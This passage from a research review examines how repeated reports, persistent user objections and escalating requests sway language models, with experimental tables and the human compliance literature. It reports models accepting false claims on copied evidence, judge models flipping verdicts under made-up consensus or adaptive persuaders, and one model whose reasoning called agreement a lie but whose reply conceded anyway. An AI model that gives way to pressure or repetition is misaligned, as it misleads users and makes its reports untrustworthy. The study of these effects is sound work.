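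They then set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, and gave the social media side extra weight in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, attributed to two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, attributed to the same user | 30.0 |

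The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured its claim over the government's, and they did the same when the second, identical table came from a different user. When a single table named both users, the models kept to the government's version. Repeating the first user's table therefore moved the models far more than naming a second user on it, and almost as much as adding a second user's table. Yet a repeated table adds no evidence, while a second user who found the fact independently adds some.

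The researchers next told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking of sources. Of the experiments on repeated claims, this comes closest to a test of commitment, because repetition influenced the models' answers despite an instruction against it. But the experiment used only one extra copy, so it shows that the models didn't fully obey the instruction from the start and can't show whether the instruction loses force as copies accumulate.

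Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a teacher whose weights stayed fixed and a student whose weights they adjusted. They trained the student to minimise

0.2 × *D*(teacher on *u*, student on *u*) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher on *u*, student on *r*)

where *u* is a prompt without repetition, *r* is the same prompt with one table repeated, and *D* measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The second term teaches the student to answer a prompt with a repeat as the teacher answers it without one. The first keeps its other answers from changing, and the researchers finished with 200 training steps on that term alone.

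They trained the model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, cut the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. When government information was compared with unsourced information, the shift fell from 45.9 to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

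This result comes from one small model and one kind of question, and all the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. A model trained this way to ignore a second table may also learn to ignore one from someone who checked the facts separately. This may have happened to some extent, because after training the model treated two tables from different users more like one table naming both users.

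### Five reports, or one report five times

A short calculation gives the difference between independent reports and copies. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of the claim is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds. After five of them, the odds are

(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9

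which is a probability of 32/41, or about 78%. If the five reports are copies of one, only the first counts. The odds are 2 to 9 and the probability is about 18%. A reader who took the copies for separate reports would be 60 percentage points too confident.

Most real cases fall between the two. Two newspapers may rely on the same witness but interview her separately, so the second report adds something, though less than a new witness would. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this range. They gave a model six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was correct 65% of the time, so a "yes" report was 1.86 times as likely if the answer was yes as if it was no. They varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, gave the model all the numbers and asked for a probability.

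Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and as one at full correlation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. At full correlation, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted the three reports as 2.9, and two open-weight models counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. Three fully correlated reports from such a source should move a model from even odds to 65%. Counting them as 2.9 reports moves it to about 86%, and counting them as 5.5 moves it to about 97%.

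Reasoning before answering may matter more than model size. Opus and Sol could do this, but the researchers had switched it off for Haiku, which could still write out some working. In a follow-up with a different answer format, Haiku wrote far less, and its correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The follow-up also ran at a different time, but the result suggests models count copies correctly when they do the calculation and overcount when they answer directly.

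Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Haiku's answers improved when the reports were fully correlated and got worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so their answers went from right to wrong whenever the later reports contained new information. An instruction to ignore repetition helps only if the repeats are copies and the model would otherwise overcount them.

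News articles don't come with a figure for how correlated they are. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles for text that another outlet had also published, and found a near-copy for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared owners or licensed content. It then tested whether models would accept 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

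| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Three copies of a report greatly increased acceptance in the two smaller models, and adding the note did not significantly change their acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, which is too strict by the calculation above because one report is still some evidence. The models were harder to persuade of false claims about things they already knew, though Phi4's acceptance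 of such claims rose from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies.

These copies carried the names of different outlets. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three to one outlet, Llama's acceptance fell to zero and phi4's to 62%. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, however, repetition from a single source changed every model's preferences. Their models had to favour one of two conflicting tables, whereas a model judging a single claim can reject it. Repetition may have more influence when the model cannot easily decline.

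The smaller models accepted claims less often after ten copies of a report than after three. The longer prompt could explain Llama's drop, because Llama accepted 40% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It doesn't explain phi4's, because phi4 accepted 93% in the same condition. However, some of phi4's answers to prompts with five or ten reports hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, and the researchers counted those as not accepted, so phi4's true decline is probably smaller than the measured one.

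*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's internal state converges as an assertion is repeated without limit, so further copies eventually stop making a difference. This is intuitively plausible, since adding one more copy to a context that already holds a thousand hardly changes it. The model may settle on the repeated answer or keep its own, which would explain why repetition sometimes fails however long it continues. Human truth ratings also level off with repetition, but that similarity alone is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

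Splitting a text into pieces can have much the same effect as repeating it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records made the answer they supported 10 to 33 percentage points more likely. In Schuster's experiment, two users also had much more influence when each had a table than when they shared one. Small models seem to give weight to each separate item of text, whether or not it adds information.

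Larger models can recognise that reports are not independent, but they don't always act on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models stories with conflicting sources and changed one feature at a time. Changing whether the evidence was independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record. That may be defensible, because these stories had no single correct answer. But it makes the near-perfect calculations of GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version, weak evidence of what such a model does when nobody asks it to calculate.

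When the small models answer directly, their answers are closer to 78% than to 18%. The best models can reach 18% if they know which reports are copies, but they may not be able to work this out themselves. Liu and colleagues prove that no method using only the text can always recover which reports share a source, because the same text can have different histories. For example, four similar articles might come from four reporters at the same press conference or from one reporter whom three others copied.

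An agent's context can contain many such copies, for example when the agent opens the same file five times. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a less obvious example: three agents that share a model, a search index or a tool may provide much less independent information than three unrelated sources would. A program that records each message's source could label such repeats, but the labels would help only if the model used them, and Llama 3.2 and phi4 mostly did not.

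### Do models have anything like fluency?

According to the fluency account of the illusory truth effect, people believe repeated sentences more because those sentences are easier to process. A standard language model does the same amount of calculation for every token it reads, so repetition doesn't make a sentence easier for it in that sense. The closest counterpart is that a repeated sentence becomes more predictable.

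The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 10%, the sentence's perplexity is 10. If the sentence has already appeared and each token now gets 90%, its perplexity falls to about 1.1. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities among several generated texts, although it was clearly not the best written.

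Researchers have used predictability as a sign of truth. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed giving a model relevant evidence and then measuring the perplexity of a claim, on the theory that a true claim shares more words with the evidence and is therefore easier to predict. If someone added copies of a false claim to the evidence, the claim's perplexity would fall and the method would rate it as more credible. The method's designers would then be making the same mistake that the fluency account attributes to people. But it doesn't follow that a model uses its own perplexity to judge whether a claim is true.

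No published experiment seems to have tested whether predictability by itself raises a model's truth ratings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measures perplexity alongside the preferences of models that judge other models' answers, but it studies bias between languages and does not repeat claims. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes biases caused by how information is presented, but it tests them by changing the order of the options.

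A direct test would repeat a sentence to make it predictable without anyone asserting it. The sentence could appear five times in a typing exercise in one context and as a statement by five different people in another. Truth ratings should rise in both contexts if they depend on predictability, but only in the second if they depend on the number of assertions.

In the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, the first round asked the model either whether a statement was true or how interesting it was. The statement was in the context in both cases, so it should have been about equally predictable, but its truth rating rose only if the first question was about something other than truth. So predictability is not enough to raise the rating when the model can copy an earlier truth rating.

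Metales and colleagues also compared identical reports with reworded ones. Exact copies should make a sentence more predictable than paraphrases do, so a fluency account would predict that models accept more claims with identical copies. Llama 3.2 did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more with different wordings. Gemini may have treated the different wordings as better evidence, because they make it look as if several reporters wrote separately. The result for Llama is harder to explain in terms of evidence, and a small model like this would be a good place to look for a fluency effect.

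## Does a model give way when a user keeps disagreeing or arguing?

A user who says "you're wrong" adds a claim to the context and also makes clear that they want a different answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by counting flips, the times a model abandons a position it held earlier in the conversation. Many older tests stopped after one objection. Newer ones continue for five, ten or 25 turns, long enough to check whether later objections have more effect than the first.

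### The same objection, word for word

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SYCON Bench, and its debate part comes close to pure repetition. The researchers told each model to argue one side of 100 debate topics, such as whether hydroelectricity is a sustainable way to meet the world's energy needs, and to keep to that side. After the model's opening answer, the user sent the same message four times, disagreeing and asking for the model's thoughts in about 250 words. The message contains no argument, and the debates also test whether the model keeps following its instruction.

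GPT-4o labelled each of the five answers as for the assigned side, neutral or against it. Anything but "for" counted as leaving the side. The benchmark has two measures:

- The turn of flip is how long a model keeps to its side before first leaving it, averaged over the debates. The published scores evidently count the turns held, since they go below 1, and a model that never leaves scores 5.
- The number of flips is how often a model switches between keeping and leaving its side, at most four times in five answers.

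A model whose answers are for, for, neutral, for and against has held for two turns and flipped three times.

| Model | Turns held (of 5) | Flips (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65 | 1.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |

The larger models and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, hardly changed their positions. Qwen2.5-7B switched sides so often that it hardly seems to have held a position at all, whereas a model worn down by repetition would switch once and not switch back.

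Hong and colleagues do not give a flip rate for each turn, but another of their figures makes a rough estimate possible. When Qwen2.5-14B began a debate on its assigned side, it was still there after the first objection in 97.85% of cases. With 100 topics, that can only mean 91 debates out of 93. To reach its average of 3.65 turns, the model must then have held its side in about 60 debates, on average, over the last three turns:

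0.93 + 0.91 + 3 × 0.603 ≈ 3.65

The model gave way in about 2% of the debates at the first objection, and in roughly 19% of the remaining debates at each later copy of it. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, giving way in 53 of 62 debates (85%) at the first objection and in about 35% of the remaining debates at each later one.

The fall in the smaller model may only mean that it gave up its weakest positions first. That can't explain the rise in Qwen2.5-14B, because if each debate had its own constant risk of the model giving way, the rate among the remaining debates could not rise. So repeating an empty objection does seem to have made it more effective. But this is one older model, and the estimate assumes that both published figures come from the same runs. There was also no control in which the user asked four neutral questions, so the cause could be the growing length of the conversation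 or the repeated request for the model's "thoughts".

Training small models as assistants may make them more likely to give way. Llama-3.1-8B kept its side after the first objection in 45% of debates, while the version without this training kept it in 94%. However, that version tended to output the same text at every later turn, so it may have only been copying its earlier answers.

### Ten turns of one kind of pressure

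*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models as judges. Companies use models to grade other models' output, for example to decide whether a reply is safe. After each verdict, the user applied one kind of pressure for ten turns: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to an expert, or a made-up report that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another condition, a second model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each time.

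The judges gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5. A score counted as flipped only if it moved by two points or more. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had flipped.

| Pressure | Yes or no, turn 1 | Yes or no, turn 10 | Score, turn 1 | Score, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
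| Made-up consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Repeating a mild tactic soon stopped working. For the first three kinds of pressure, the totals barely changed after turn 2, and for the made-up consensus they levelled off at about turn 4. Only the adaptive persuader kept gaining until the end, though its success rate per turn also fell. It flipped 30.5% of the yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn and, assuming flipped verdicts stayed flipped, an average of about 4.6% of the remaining ones on each later turn.

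Mild doubt is a partial exception. Averaged over the two formats, it had flipped about 7% of verdicts after the first turn and 20% after the tenth. Most of that increase must have come when the user expressed doubt a second time, since little changed after turn 2.

The researchers also measured how often verdicts change without pressure. When they repeated the question, added a random string to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Pressure clearly changes more verdicts than that. But this baseline comes from asking once in a fresh conversation, and the proper comparison for ten turns of pressure would be ten turns of neutral follow-up questions.

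Two design choices raise the flip rates reported in *Jagged Judges*. The paper reports that an adversarial persuader flipped 62% to 91% of verdicts, but it counts a verdict as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded. A single persuader flipped about half. Three attempts succeed more often than one even if the judge is no weaker on the third. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, scripted pressure flipped 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, though the persuaders succeeded just as often.

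### A user who keeps finding new arguments

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely believes something false and never gives it up. This simulated user answered each reply with one sentence, which had to contain a new argument, example or detail. It could choose from 24 tactics, including citing a trusted source, showing irritation and flatly disagreeing.

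One hundred conversations started with a question containing a false assumption, for example that traffic lights use sensors that weigh the cars. Another hundred started with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A conversation ended if the model collapsed, meaning it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Vague or partial concessions did not count as collapse.

For the false assumptions, the four commercial models had collapsed in 25% to 51% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65% to 97% by turn 25. These totals can only rise, but they can be used to calculate the average chance of collapse per turn among conversations in which the model had not yet collapsed. The table leaves out the two to eight conversations per model in which the model never stated the correct fact.

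| Model | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Claude's rate fell almost from the start, while the rates for DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra stayed level for ten turns before falling. Gemini's rate doubled. After turn 5, Gemini had not yet collapsed in 49 conversations, but by turn 10 it had collapsed in 42 of them, so its later columns include seven conversations or fewer.

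The models held out better against stereotypes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to training that specifically penalises endorsing them. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in none of those conversations in the first five turns, in ten over the next five, and in another ten by turn 25, so a five-turn test would have recorded no collapses.

Tang and colleagues also tested three small Olmo models that could see only the last ten turns, so their context stopped growing. One, which had no training as an assistant, often just repeated a fixed reply. By the same calculation for false assumptions, the rate for the other two stayed between about 4% and 9% per turn, roughly what a constant risk would produce. But these models differ from the commercial ones in so many ways that the limited context may not explain the steady rate.

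The user had to say something new every time, so the rise in Gemini's rate isn't evidence about repetition itself. Tang and colleagues varied the user's messages in tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. By turn 5, the model had collapsed in 50% of conversations when the user had the full set of tactics, 33% when the user had only four, and 20% when the user followed SYCON Bench's prewritten messages. The content of the messages evidently mattered, even when the number of turns was the same.

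Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns that used them, compared with 22% for flat disagreement and 20% for attempts at logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so if it tended to use emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening, the comparison exaggerates their effect.

Several of the models output their reasoning before the reply. In the collapses where reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. In such cases the model has the right answer available and gives the wrong one, which is closer to a failure of commitment than to a change of belief.

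The decline was also not always gradual. A weaker answer did not reliably predict a later collapse, and some models returned to the correct position after conceding. The automatic judge may have recorded some collapses by mistake. A human checker agreed with it 86% of the time on the false assumptions, and because a conversation ended the first time the judge recorded a collapse, each extra turn increased the risk of ending it in error.

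### Arguments from another model, and long reading

Geng and colleagues used real arguments when they compared a model's opinions and actions before and after a task that filled its context. To measure opinions, they asked the same question both times, and the model either chose between two positions or gave a rating from 0 to 100. To measure actions, they gave the model a job in which each available action implied one of the positions. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

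In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion condition, only one model tried to convince the other, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or encouraging empathy. In two further conditions, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online, with nobody trying to persuade it, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

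The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
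| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in most cases after debate or persuasion. The choice of technique made a modest difference, and GPT-5 changed between 61% and 66% of its positions under four of the techniques. Its rating on the 0 to 100 scale moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate.

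The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude at two, four and up to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the rounds went on. A developer who only asks a model for its opinion after a few rounds could therefore conclude that the effect has stopped when the model's actions are still changing.

It isn't clear how many of these changes the context caused. The main account of the experiment describes no control in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. Suppose a model picks position A 80% of the time, whatever the context contains. Two independent answers will then differ in

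2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of cases, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated positions after a debate. Chance can't explain everything. Two independent answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time on average, so GPT-5's 72.7% is too high, and after reading, the models' stated positions generally moved in the political direction of the text. The smaller figures are harder to interpret.

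Some of the changes made a model more cautious. For each risky request, one model would answer and the other would refuse. Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals made it more likely to convince its partner that a request might be harmful.

When models read political texts, the effect of length depended on the text's slant. Shifts generally grew as conservative material increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, whereas progressive material either moved a model early or not at all. The models leaned progressive to begin with, so they had more room to move the other way. In a smaller test with ten of the survey topics, Grok 4 shifted in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. It still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases when up to 200 of the sentences closest to each topic were blanked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall slant matters more than what it says on the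 topic. They may be right, but a text of up to 80,000 words can easily contain more than 200 relevant sentences.

### When changing the answer is right

Most of these tests would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answer, even though such a model would be useless in a discussion. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases that a flip rate counts together. Capitulation is when a model drops a supported position although the user has offered only insistence, distress or status. Warranted updating is when it changes its position because the user has supplied relevant new facts or reasoning.

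Their example is a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model first points out that the delay doesn't prove intent. It should change its view if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate, but not just because she asks it to take her side.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran SYCON Bench's flip measure on 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence and the model should update, and it recorded a flip in 25 of them. This result doesn't undermine the original debate scores, since the user in those debates never gives a reason, but it is a problem for using the measure on conversations with real arguments.

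They also repeated an older test, SycEval, which challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. GPT-4o marked 93 of 400 answers as changing between right and wrong after the challenge, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same 400 answers, marked only 40. The researchers' own judge found no sycophancy in 20 of those 40. They checked these 20 by hand and found that nine were valid corrections and eleven were correct answers that had only been reworded.

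In ten-message conversations run by Pulipaka and colleagues, the most common failure was giving in to pressure, which happened in a third of the sycophancy scenarios on average across eight recent models. None of the models ever failed to update when the evidence called for it, even with a system prompt that put accuracy first and sharply reduced capitulation, so resisting pressure need not conflict with accepting evidence. The researchers also report that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, which they take as a sign that sycophancy builds up. But each conversation has five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first one if failure were equally likely at every reply, and much of the pressure in the scenarios comes later.

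Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that a user's objection can lead a model to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. They gave models an arithmetic task with a known answer, left the model's earlier answer in the context, and added one line from the user. When the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than correct ones. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and it gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would count both as sycophancy.

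In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the flips under scripted pressure moved away from the correct verdict, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Flipping therefore made the judges less accurate overall. But even when the right answers are known, these percentages don't prove that pressure is especially good at overturning correct verdicts. A judge that is right 70% of the time and changes verdicts at random will also move away from the correct one in 70% of its flips.

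### What a flip rate depends on

Huang and Zhang compared each objection with a matched control, a replay of the conversation that dropped the objection but kept the request to answer again. The earlier answer was usually the model's own, though the researchers could also insert one. They measured the objection's effect as the share of answers the model changed with the objection minus the share it changed without it. On the longest arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. Without a control, those changes would have looked like a response to the user's disagreement.

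They also compared different kinds of objection on 240 short moral questions. GPT-5-mini's flip rate rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 when the user just expressed disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by 3 points with a stated opinion and 15 with bare disagreement. Across ten models, susceptibility to a stated opinion was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to bare disagreement (−0.01). SYCON Bench's debates use bare disagreement, so a model that scores well there may still give way to a user who states the answer they want.

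Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times before applying any pressure, to see how consistently the model answered. An opposing opinion had about 40 points more effect on questions where the model's answers were divided than on those it answered the same way every time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall and 92 points on its ten most divided questions. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many questions with divided answers the test includes.

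Not every recent model gives way. Claude Opus 5 did not measurably change its position on the moral questions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. These experiments used a single objection, so they don't show how either model would respond to repeated objections.

They do help explain why flip rates so often fall with repetition, since positions close to undecided would drop out first. *Jagged Judges* found the same kind of difference between cases. The verdicts its nine models had disagreed on before any pressure also flipped most often (a correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude). When cases differ in this way, the average flip rate can fall even while the risk for each position rises.

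The rises are harder to explain away, but there are few of them, and each has another possible cause. The Qwen2.5-14B test had no neutral control, and the user gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra new arguments every turn. An experimenter could extend Huang and Zhang's method to test for these other causes by grouping the questions by how divided the model's answers were at the start, then comparing ten identical objections with ten neutral follow-ups of the same length. If the gap in the flip rate per turn widened within a group, sorting, length and new arguments could not easily explain it.

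## Does granting a small request lead to granting a larger one?

A user who meets a refusal can repeat the request or ask for something bigger or smaller. Salespeople and charity collectors have long varied the size of their requests in two ways. With the foot-in-the-door technique, they ask for a small favour and, once it is granted, ask for the larger one they want. With the door-in-the-face technique, they ask for far too much, accept the refusal, and then ask for what they wanted. Both are supposed to make the real request more likely to succeed. If both worked on language models, the simplest explanation would be that any earlier request makes a model more likely to comply, which would be a kind of wear. Experiments from 2026 make it possible to check this.

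### The soap survey and the road sign

Freedman and Fraser (1966) named the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance without pressure*. In their first experiment, they phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, in the name of a consumers' organisation and asked each to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. Most of the women had already had a call from the same organisation three days earlier, and the content of that call varied.

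| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| The woman answered a few questions about soap | 52.8% |
| She agreed to answer questions, but the caller asked none | 33.3% |
| The caller described the organisation and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

The call that only described the organisation controlled for familiarity, since people might be more willing to let in strangers from an organisation they have heard of. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, notes that neither this call nor the one in which the women only promised to answer questions raised agreement significantly above the level with no call. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain the result, and doing the small favour seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it.

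These percentages include women who refused the soap questions. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that about a third of the women refused them and that none of these women later agreed to the visit. About 79% of the women who answered the questions must therefore have agreed to the visit. This figure isn't comparable with the 22% who agreed without a first call, because the soap questions filtered out the least cooperative women. If a third of the women in the control group were just as uncooperative, the rest of that group agreed at a rate of 33%. The ratio of 79% to 33% is the same as the ratio of 53% to 22%.

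In the second, more famous experiment, the researchers asked residents to put up a large, badly lettered road-safety sign that would hide most of the front of their house for a week or more. Only 4 of 24 people (17%) agreed when this was the first request they received. Two weeks before the large request, a different person had asked other residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of the people asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% later agreed to the large one. For each of the other three small requests, 47% to 48% did.

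The groups had 19 to 25 people each, so these figures are rough. The experiment also had no condition comparable to the call without a request. Macmillan Learning notes that the paper counts everyone the researchers approached and doesn't report how many granted the small request, so strictly speaking the experiment measures the effect of being asked.

### Weaker results since then

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports that no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, and describes the average effects in meta-analyses as low. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original phone experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

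That result may reflect the request more than the technique. Compliance fell over the decade, and Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let five or six unknown men into her home because of a phone call. If nearly everyone refuses with or without a first call, the experiment can't detect a difference. Dolinski lists successes with more ordinary requests, such as donating to charity or answering personal survey questions. The meta-analyses he cites suggest that the technique works whether or not the same person makes both requests, and that the delay between them matters little.

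### Do people draw conclusions from their own favours?

The best-known explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they infer other people's. Someone who does a small favour, with no payment or threat to explain it, concludes that they are a helpful person. Agreeing to the larger request then fits how they see themselves.

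Payment should undermine the effect, because it gives people another reason for having done the favour. Dolinski describes a test by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir, who asked people for a 25-minute interview. When this was the only request, 45% agreed. The rate was 64% among people who had given a five-minute interview for free two days earlier, but 33% among those who had been offered $1.50 for it. In another experiment, a man in a supermarket asked shoppers to watch his bag. When he gave a weak reason (a lost dollar bill), 80% of them later told a second stranger about a parcel the stranger had dropped. When he gave a good reason (a lost wallet), 45% did, compared with 35% of shoppers who had not watched a bag.

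Other findings fit this explanation less well. Gorassini and Olson measured both of its steps in the same people. After doing a small favour, participants rated themselves as more helpful on average and were more willing to grant a larger request. But those who had come to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely than the control group to grant the larger request.

Rittle suggested that granting a small request changes how people see helping, rather than how they see themselves. In his experiment, people who had helped a child with a vending machine expected less trouble from helping strangers, but did not rate themselves as significantly more altruistic. Critics replied that most of these people had helped without being asked, so the experiment may not have tested the foot-in-the-door technique at all. Self-perception seems better at explaining when the effect appears than who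 shows it.

If self-perception explains why a model grants a larger request after a small one, the effect should appear only when the model itself granted the small request. Within a conversation, a model's only record of its own past is the text labelled as the assistant's.

### Asking for too much first

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reviews the human research on the opposite technique before trying it on models. In the original field experiment (Cialdini et al., 1975), 16.7% of people granted a request when asked directly and 50.0% granted it after refusing a larger one. A direct replication in 2021 also found the effect. Across the literature, the effect is much smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a 30% rate of agreement to about 38%.

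The door-in-the-face technique also works under narrower conditions than the foot-in-the-door technique. The same person normally has to make both requests in one continuous interaction, and a good cause helps. An outrageous first request can make people less likely to agree to the second than if they had been asked for it directly. Psychologists still disagree about why the technique works. People may see the smaller request as a concession that deserves one in return, it may seem small by contrast, or they may feel guilty about refusing the first.

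Both techniques involve only two requests, and it's less clear that people agree to more and more over a longer series. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), students reported dice throws for money over 20 rounds and could easily lie. Lying became more common round by round when the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round. When they paid for all 20, lying first rose and then fell. The students weren't granting requests, so the study is only a loose parallel, but it shows that one small wrong doesn't always lead to more.

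### An easier question before a harder one

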